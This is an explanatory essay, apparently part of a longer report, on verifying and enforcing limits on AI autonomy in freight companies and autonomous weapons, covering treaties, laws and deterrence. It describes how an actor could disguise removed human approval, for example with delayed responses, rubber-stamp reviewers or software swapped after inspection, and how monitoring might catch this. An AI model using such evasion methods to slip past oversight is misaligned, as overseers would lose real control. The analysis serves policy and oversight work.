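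Giving up a technology is also a bigger sacrifice when it is useful every day. A country without biological weapons loses an advantage only if it goes to war, but a freight company that keeps its dispatchers instead of replacing them with AI has to pay them every month. Its managers would have to renew that decision at every budget meeting, even when they are losing customers to a cheaper rival.

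Autonomy is also easy to copy. The Soviet programme needed tens of thousands of people, and Japan needed years to build a battleship, but a company that already uses an AI adviser may only need to change a setting. In this respect autonomy is more like embryo editing, where many actors could defect, except that the company doesn't need rare skills or a willing patient.

Rivals may not be able to see the change, because the approval records can look the same as before. Secrecy helped protect everyone else's restraint in the Soviet case, but it would not protect the other freight companies. They would see the defector's lower prices and faster quotes even if they never learned how it produced them. They could come under pressure to automate without any evidence of a breach to take to a regulator.

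Maas is cautious about AI for similar reasons. He thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features weak or absent in AI.

Some narrow uses of autonomy look more like the technologies people have given up. A state with missiles hidden on submarines gains little by letting software decide when to launch them, because its leaders already have time to think. Weapons that hunt people without human approval might provoke the same disgust as blinding lasers, though the Geneva talks of November 2026 produced no binding rules. But governments banned blinding lasers before armies relied on them, and armies are coming to rely more on autonomous drones with each year of war in Ukraine.

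## How the removal of humans could be detected

Verification, or checking that an actor complies with a law or agreement, is unusually hard for limits on autonomy because a permitted system and a forbidden one may differ by a single setting. A drone or a freight company's booking system that no longer waits for human approval looks the same as before. By contrast, naval rivals in the 1930s could watch a battleship being built in a shipyard.

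### The same machine with or without approval

Some weapons can already find, track and rank targets, then wait for a person to approve the attack. Gubrud and Altmann warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Inspectors could in principle read the software, but in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann expects armed forces to refuse to allow this. Even if they agreed, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

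*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the problem. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are much more hopeful about rules for computing in data centres. One co-author works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised.

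Seeing a weapon in use may not show whether a human is controlling it. In 2021 United Nations investigators suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked fighters in Libya without a link to an operator. According to Lawfare, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied this but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of such attacks.

### Three things to verify

A promise that a person approves every action makes three claims, and each needs different evidence:

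- **An approval step exists.** The freight company's system can't send a quote until somebody clicks a button.
- **A person uses it.** A dispatcher clicks the button, and no script does it for them.
- **The person can really judge.** The dispatcher has the time, skill and information to spot a bad quote, and is free to reject it.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* similarly distinguishes control that engineers design into a weapon from a "finger on the button" during its use. An inspector could check the design by examining one sample weapon, but would need evidence from each attack to know who was controlling the weapon.

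A person's ability to judge is the hardest thing to check. On 28 February 2026, during American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that identified outdated data in the Pentagon's Maven system as the likely cause. The data still classed the school as a military compound. An officer who saw only that data could have approved the strike conscientiously and still had no real chance to stop the mistake.

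Governments have not agreed on how much an operator must know. According to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), a United Nations expert group said in 2018 that operators need reliable information about a weapon and assurance that it suits its surroundings. Gubrud and Altmann want more. In their proposal, a commander must be able to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. "Meaningful human control", the usual phrase in these debates, still has no clear and enforceable standard, according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?*

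The timing of approval is also in dispute. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that commanders could authorise a weapon's actions in advance, as patients record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. A commander would then have time to think, but nobody would approve the particular attack. An agreement would have to state whether advance authorisation counts as human approval. Otherwise, inspectors could examine the same records and reach opposite conclusions.

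### Response times and staffing

A regulator could ask the freight company for a quote at three in the morning. If a detailed answer arrives in four seconds, nobody read the answer before it was sent. Altmann similarly lists reactions that seem too fast for a person among the signs that a weapon is acting autonomously.

But the company could program its system to wait five minutes before answering. It would lose some speed and still save the dispatchers' wages. An air force that automated to react faster would gain little if it added such a delay, so response times are better evidence when speed is the reason for automating. A fast response can also be within the rules, for instance if they allow automatic missile defence.

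The number of operators gives another clue. The average time available for each decision is

operators × working time / number of decisions

A regulator could use payroll and sales records to calculate the maximum share of quotes that humans could have properly checked, without seeing any software. Suppose five dispatchers work eight hours each and the company sends 2,400 quotes a day. If a proper check takes five minutes, they can have checked at most 480 quotes, or 20 per cent. Similarly, Altmann suggests counting the groups into which a drone swarm splits, because too many independent groups would need an implausible number of operators.

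If a company has too few operators to judge each case, that is strong evidence that people aren't doing so. Having enough operators is only weak evidence that they are, because some may do other work and the rest may approve everything. A company could also hide reviewers it employs abroad, which would make it look more automated than it is.

### Sealed records of each approval

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to check approvals afterwards without revealing military secrets during a war. It would work like this:

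1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design everyone can inspect, turns the record into a short code called a hash and adds the time. Changing any part of the record would change its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
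3. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. International inspectors regularly collect the codes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors ask for some of the records, recalculate their hashes and check that the command came before the shot.

The inspectors needn't examine every attack. If a share f of attacks had no approval and they picked n records at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be

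1 − (1 − f)^n

Inspectors who checked 100 randomly chosen attack records would have an 87 per cent chance of catching a state that skipped human approval in 2 per cent of attacks. If the state skipped it in only 0.1 per cent, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. The state must also register every weapon, because an attack by a hidden drone would leave no code for inspectors to pick.

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was accurate to begin with or that the operator was paying attention. Inspectors could test attention by planting errors, as Yin and colleagues did. If they slipped 40 bad quotes into the freight company's queue, a dispatcher who catches 60 per cent of errors would reject about 24, and one who catches 5 per cent would reject about two. Armies could run similar tests in exercises, though operators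 who knew about the test might be more careful than usual.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks. But he says that the scheme still needs development and testing, and that researchers have not yet systematically studied how a state might cheat. Drones that destroy themselves in an attack need a different version of the scheme, because the attack also destroys their glass box.

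### Attestation by hardware

With hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed statement of which software it is running. An outsider can check the signature without seeing the software. Harack and colleagues note that some leading AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have the necessary security features. A data centre might use them to prove it was running an approved version of a booking system, including the part that waits for a click.

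The chip can't detect whether a dispatcher or a script produced the click. It also can't always distinguish a permitted action from a forbidden one. For example, a security company and a criminal might run identical computations to find a flaw in a bank's software.

Weapons are harder to check than data centres because they move and may be destroyed, and because their owners want to keep their designs secret. Harack and colleagues consider four things a state might try to prove about weapons.

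| What the state would prove | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't fire the weapon | Inspectors examine the hardware | A computer elsewhere could send the command to fire |
| The weapon has too little computing power to act alone | Inspectors examine its processor, memory and power supply | An enemy could use what the inspectors learn to defeat the weapon |
| The approved software is installed | A chip reports a "fingerprint" of the software | The state could change the software later, and locking it would block ordinary updates |
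| The weapon obeyed the rules in use | Sealed records | The evidence may arrive after the war, and human examiners might learn military secrets |

A weapon that required permission from a distant computer to fire would need a working radio link. Jamming that link could stop the weapon from firing, so the requirement would have some value even if no person were involved.

### Records of computing use

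Much of the work on verifying AI agreements concerns large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes six largely independent "layers" of evidence: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

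The technical layers would let inspectors compare what a data centre's owner declares with what the data centre does. If its electricity use implied that 10,000 chips were busy and the owner could account for only 8,000, inspectors would ask about the other 2,000. This could expose a secret training run or a large hidden workforce of AI agents.

Monitoring computing use would reveal little about human approval, because the freight company's system needs about the same computing power to draft a quote whether or not a dispatcher reads it. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, which excludes a small company's booking system and the computer on a drone. A jump in computing use without a matching rise in staff might justify a closer look, but the company could just have more customers.

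### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can visit control rooms, watch exercises, interview staff and check that the glass boxes work. They may also find a violation before a weapon enters service. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing with the autonomy switched on, and that a state would struggle to hide such testing on a large scale. That argument is probably weaker now, because developers can do more of the testing in simulation and armies can collect data from piloted drones in combat.

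A company that expects an inspection can put people at the screens for the day. Surprise inspections would make this harder, but states dislike them because inspectors may learn other secrets. States have also become less willing to accept inspectors of any kind. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

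Whistleblowers can describe what happens when no inspector is present, and may be the best source on whether reviewers have time to think and whether managers punish those who reject too much. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but not certain to work, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each insider independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 63 per cent with 100 insiders but only 5 per cent with five.

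Insiders may take years to reveal a violation. The Soviet biological weapons programme was huge, but no defector from it reached the West until 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons was signed. Changing a drone's settings might involve only a few engineers, which leaves fewer people who could report it. A company that dismisses its dispatchers creates many witnesses with a reason to complain, although an angry former employee may exaggerate. Dispatchers who have gradually stopped checking the AI's decisions may not want to report themselves.

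### What exists and what is still a proposal

| Kind of evidence | Already available | Not yet built or proven |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed approval records | Hashing software and routine recordings of remote-controlled attacks | Glass boxes and an organisation to inspect them |
| Hardware attestation | Security features in some AI chips | Versions that rival states would trust, and versions for weapons |
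| Records of computing use | Power meters and satellite images of data centres | Purpose-built traffic monitors and secure computers to analyse the results |
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | Experience from other arms agreements and industries | Programmes that test whether people really judge an AI's actions |

Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more research is done. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a wider system would take one to three years of intense work. Both groups describe what governments could do if they wanted to, and neither estimate covers approvals on a battlefield.

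### Whether detection comes in time

Verification can work perfectly and still come too late. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, quotes a test from Paul Nitze, a former American deputy secretary of defense. The other side must be able to detect a significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator its benefit. For a limit on autonomy, this means that

detection time + response time < breakout time

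Breakout time is how long an actor takes to gain a decisive advantage after first breaching a limit. It differs greatly between a company and an army, as two hypothetical cases illustrate.

In the first case, a freight company with 60 dispatchers replaces five a month with AI for a year. A regulator notices from the company's second quarterly staffing return and needs another six months to investigate and get a court order. In the second case, a state has 2,000 armed drones that wait for a pilot's approval. One night it switches them all to automatic mode within ten minutes and destroys its neighbour's air bases. The neighbour realises within an hour that the drones are reacting faster than people could, but it needs two days to bring in allied forces.

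| | Freight company | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 6 months | 1 hour |
| Response time | 6 months | 48 hours |
| Breakout time | 3 years | 6 hours |
| Is there time to respond? | Yes | No |

The regulator can stop the company from dominating the market, but perhaps can't stop rivals from copying it. If rivals start dismissing their own dispatchers after eight months, an order that arrives after twelve is too late to save those jobs. Monthly staffing returns and a temporary order might cut the delay to five months. Neither would help if the company kept its dispatchers on the payroll and only switched off the approval step, because the staffing returns would look normal.

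Faster detection wouldn't save the neighbouring state, since its response alone takes eight times as long as the attack. It would have to respond faster or make the attack slower. It could keep allied forces nearby, hide its aircraft or negotiate a limit on how many drones each side keeps near the border. It could also prepare an automatic counter-attack, but that would remove the human decision that the agreement was meant to protect.

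Switching to automatic mode won't often produce a decisive advantage within six hours. A state whose forces can survive a surprise attack has much longer to respond, so even sealed records that arrive months later could support a penalty. An agreement that also banned testing would let inspectors look for violations earlier. If the drones needed a year of tests in automatic mode, inspectors would have that year to detect the tests.

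### Counting chips and weapons instead

Governments could cap computing power, because AI chips are easier to count than approvals. The chips are physical objects, a handful of companies make them, and Harack and colleagues put the number of cutting-edge ones at a few million in 2025. A cap would limit how many agents an actor could run, which would reduce the gain from removing people even if nobody could tell whether the actor had removed them.

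The cap would restrict supervised AI as much as autonomous AI. A hospital whose doctors check every AI diagnosis might need as many chips as a call centre with no staff, so a cap low enough to constrain the call centre could also constrain the hospital. Regulators could license extra chips for the hospital, but they would then have to verify that its doctors actually checked the diagnoses. A fixed cap also weakens as software improves. If the computing needed to run an agent halved every year, the same cap would allow eight times as many agents after three years.

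For weapons, the easiest rule to verify would be a ban on all armed drones, piloted or not. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and the points under a wing where missiles attach. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a precedent, since it banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles within a certain range whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. But Altmann counts about 40 countries that already own armed drones and thinks it is too late for a complete ban. Such a ban would also outlaw piloted weapons such as Ukraine's fibre-optic drones.

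A narrower rule could tie the number of drones to the number of trained pilots. A state with 500 pilots and 500 drones could add little to its force by removing the pilots, because it would have no extra drones to send. But an army that loses several drones per pilot each week needs a large stock of spares, and inspectors couldn't easily distinguish those spares from an autonomous reserve.

States can also limit where a weapon operates and what it can do. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists control over a weapon's parameters and environment as alternatives or additions to human control during use. An agreement might allow automatic interceptors with a range of two kilometres around a base. Inspectors could measure the range, and neighbours could see if the interceptors appeared anywhere else. Such a limit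 would not affect most piloted weapons, but the interceptors could fire within the two kilometres without human approval.

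## Which limits on autonomy exist and what would enforce them

Inspectors can measure an interceptor's range only if some agreement limits it. No treaty yet limits how autonomous a weapon may be, although most governments say they want one. Existing limits on companies cover particular decisions, such as firing a worker, but not most other uses of autonomous AI.

### The vote in New York and the talks in Geneva

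On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The vote was in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state.

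Assembly resolutions like this aren't binding, but they show how states' positions have changed. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records a 2023 vote of 164 to 5 on a milder text that mainly asked states for their views. India voted against it, and the United States neither opposed it nor abstained.

Binding rules would most likely come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already includes the ban on blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the treaty's 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations that a majority wanted, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

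The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States wanted five years to discuss optional guidelines. Russia, with no support from any other state, held up the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

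KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators announced a compromise under which a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument" and then recommend whether it should be binding. The states that oppose binding rules will be able to block them again in 2028.

Forty countries wanted new law in 2021, and more than 95 supported a treaty at the 2026 conference, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. This growth made little difference because decisions required consensus. *Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) finds that the consensus rule hasn't produced the concessions on autonomous weapons that negotiators usually expect it to draw from every side. The two sides have stayed apart because several great powers have consistently opposed new rules, while weaker states have formed coalitions to gain influence.

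The consensus rule gives a veto to the states most able to defect. But a treaty without them would mostly restrain states that were unlikely to build such weapons first.

### What the experts agreed

The experts already have a text to work from, a set of "elements" they adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements include a description of an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of its intended purpose.

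He also distinguished choosing a type of target from choosing a specific target. The ten drones sent to destroy any tank in a valley would count as autonomous because the software picks the tanks. They would probably not count if the commander had picked a particular column of tanks.

Limits on autonomy could be easier to inspect if they were based on what a weapon can do. A weapon that can choose its own targets but normally waits for approval seems to meet the description of an autonomous weapon even while approval is still required. Inspectors would then have to establish only the weapon's capabilities, not who controlled each attack.

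But the elements don't ban autonomous weapons as such. They rule out uses that can't comply with the laws of war, and require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance. Italy's delegate said that people can exercise this control and judgment directly or indirectly, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Turkey stated for the record that the text doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon. The elements therefore require oversight, much as the Pentagon's directive does, but not a person's approval of each attack.

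Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the final version, which no longer mentions ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development. Losing traceability and the references to design and development would matter most to an inspector. A rule on development could apply while a weapon was still in testing, and a weapon whose decisions nobody can trace leaves little evidence afterwards.

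### Why some states object

Russia says that the laws of war already apply to weapons with AI and that nobody has made a convincing case for extra restrictions. It also claims that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes, which would leave a rival with no common standard to check Russia against.

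The United States objects partly to the wording. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that existing law didn't require and that states understood in different ways. It preferred to spell out how existing law applies to these weapons. The criticism is fair, since nobody can enforce a phrase that each army defines for itself, but it applies equally to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's own directive.

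India wants any rules to reflect states' different security needs and not to restrict research. China says it favours a binding treaty "when conditions have matured", a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations regards as calculated ambiguity.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law places duties on people and states, not on machines. Anews explains that a commander remains legally responsible for an attack but may not know which target an autonomous weapon will hit, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross would therefore ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict the rest. Its proposal would probably still allow automatic guns that shoot down missiles.

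A state can vote against a resolution and still support the practice it calls for. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over the command of nuclear weapons by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although all three had publicly committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

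### What the law asks of companies

The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems but covers many civilian ones. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The article also mentions the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires an employer that uses such a system to assign competent people to oversee it.

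These articles require oversight but usually let the system act without approval. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border agencies. An amending law has postponed most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

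An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer to limiting autonomy. Since 2018 it has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied it to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Judges can therefore sometimes check whether human review was meaningful, at least when a victim knows about the decision and can afford to sue.

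California's 2026 law directly limits autonomy by banning employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025. The new law doesn't stop employers from replacing workers with AI. For example, a freight company's AI can't dismiss a dispatcher by itself, but a manager can still dismiss all the dispatchers and give their work to the AI.

Illinois has chosen audits, which are closer to disclosure than to a limit on autonomy. An outside auditor can check whether an AI developer follows its own safety procedures, but an audit doesn't by itself require those procedures to keep a person involved in any decision.

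The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures supervise the company rather than each action its AI takes. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. As a large customer, the government can pressure the signatories, but in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic it used that pressure against a limit on autonomy.

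### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account of deterrence in 1968. If an actor gains G by breaking a rule, pays a penalty F if caught, and has a probability p of being caught and punished, the penalty deters a purely self-interested actor when

p × F > G

Suppose a freight company with a turnover of €1 billion uses AI to screen drivers' job applications, a high-risk use under the AI Act. It saves €4 million a year by dismissing the human overseers the Act requires. The maximum fine for this breach is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the company could pay up to €30 million.

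The maximum fine outweighs one year's saving if the company has more than a 13 per cent chance of paying it. If the company expects to save the money for three years before anyone investigates, the chance must exceed 40 per cent. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and with a fine of €6 million, the chance would have to exceed 67 per cent to outweigh even one year's saving. The company cannot be fined under the duty until it takes effect in December 2027.

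Erosion also lowers p, because a company can keep two overseers who never reject anything. A regulator could partly offset this by planting errors, or by ordering the company to repay everything it saved.

### When the winner can escape punishment

The calculation changes if breaking the rule might bring a decisive advantage, because a winner may become too powerful to punish. Let w be the probability that the violator wins outright before anyone can act, and V the value of winning. It then keeps V and pays nothing. With probability 1 − w it gains only G and still risks the fine. The fine deters it when

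p × F > G + wV/(1 − w)

A hypothetical AI developer has a turnover of €10 billion and would ordinarily gain €100 million by removing its human overseers. It values a decisive advantage at €100 billion, and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and punished if it doesn't win.

| Chance of winning outright (w) | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | €0.2 billion |
| 1% | €2.2 billion |
| 5% | €10.7 billion |
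| 10% | €22.4 billion |

A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be €300 million, which is enough in the first row and far too little in the others. At a 5 per cent chance of winning, the fine would have to exceed a year's turnover. No regulator can collect more than a company owns, so raising the fine eventually stops working.

Enforcers can still reduce w by acting before the breakout time has passed. A court order that stops a system within a week may therefore deter more than a huge fine imposed five years later. Similarly, a threat to punish the loser of a war does little to deter a government that expects to win.

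### Enforcing a limit against a state

No court can collect a fine from a great power, so other states would have to make defection costly themselves.

**Trade and chip restrictions** are the least violent option. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which it can do because very few companies make them. But the restrictions work slowly. Chips a state has already installed keep running, and sanctions haven't kept Western parts out of Russian drones. Chinese developers have also continued to produce capable models, including the GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on it. Like a cap on computing power, chip restrictions wouldn't specifically stop a defector from removing its people.

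**Retaliation in kind** means that if one state removes its pilots, its rivals remove theirs. The threat is believable because the rivals might want to do so anyway. Many states that signed the 1925 ban on poison gas reserved the right to use gas in reply, and in the Second World War Britain and Germany held large stocks without using them against each other's armies. If the threat fails to deter, carrying it out means both sides have removed their pilots. Retaliation also comes too late if the first attack is decisive.

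**Sabotage** is meant to solve that problem of timing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed it under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI could disrupt the project with hackers and, if that failed, bomb the computers. In the inequality, sabotage lowers w instead of raising F. A government would have less reason to start the race if it expected sabotage.

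The threat of sabotage suits a project that needs an enormous data centre, which rivals can find from the air. It works poorly against ordinary autonomy, because rivals can't bomb a software setting and the computers on thousands of drones are scattered and cheap. Rivals might also attack by mistake and start the war they feared. A saboteur would respond to a project's growing power, whether or not people approved its every step. Sabotage might therefore preserve the balance between states without keeping people involved in the states' decisions.

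A coalition could act without waiting for every state. Governments wrote the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions outside the consensus-based convention. Stop Killer Robots has suggested discussing autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. South Korea, India and South Africa oppose splitting the talks this way, partly because they want the major military powers involved.

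The landmine treaty offers some support for both sides. More than 160 states joined, and the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they felt threatened by Russia, which the treaty didn't bind. A coalition against autonomous weapons would probably come under the same pressure where its members border a threatening country that hasn't joined.

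Members could also make it expensive to stay outside, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined. If an outsider sold members $200 billion of goods a year, a 5 per cent tariff would cost it up to $10 billion a year, which might be more than it saved by automating its border patrols. The tariff wouldn't deter a country that hoped automation would help it win a war, so a coalition facing that danger would also need its own defences.

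### Whether the enforcer becomes the dominant power

An enforcer strong enough to stop any defector might come to dominate the rest. It could cut off a country's chip supply, inspect its secrets or disable its data centres. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some future technologies might be so destructive that only very effective policing and strong global governance could contain them. He acknowledged that a tyrant could also use such powers.

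One reply is that the power to stop something is narrower than the power to command. A competition regulator can block a merger but can't run the companies. But an enforcer can trade its permission for other things. In August 2025 the American government agreed to license some chip sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, a condition with no obvious connection to security.

Dividing the power offers better protection. Suppose ten states must vote on each penalty. Each state independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a justified penalty and a 30 per cent chance of supporting an unjustified one.

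| Rule for imposing a penalty | Justified penalties imposed | Unjustified penalties imposed |
|---|---|---|
| One state decides alone | 90% | 30% |
| All ten must agree | 35% | Almost none |
| Seven of the ten must agree | 99% | 1% |

Requiring seven votes prevents most abuse without the deadlock of the Geneva talks. This result depends on the states judging independently, but allies often vote together. It also depends on no member being able to ignore the vote, which is doubtful if one member supplies most of the chips or weapons. The supply of advanced chips is already partly divided, since American companies design most of them, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a Dutch company builds essential machines for making them.

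Supporters of enforcement can also reply that if one actor could gain a decisive advantage, a lack of enforcement would still leave the world with a dominant power, one that had broken the rules to get there. This argument is only as strong as the evidence that the advantage would be decisive. A national regulator, whose powers courts and voters can limit, can deal with a freight company that dismisses its dispatchers. A global enforcer, with the risk it brings, is therefore worth considering only for the few military and AI projects that might let one actor overpower the rest.
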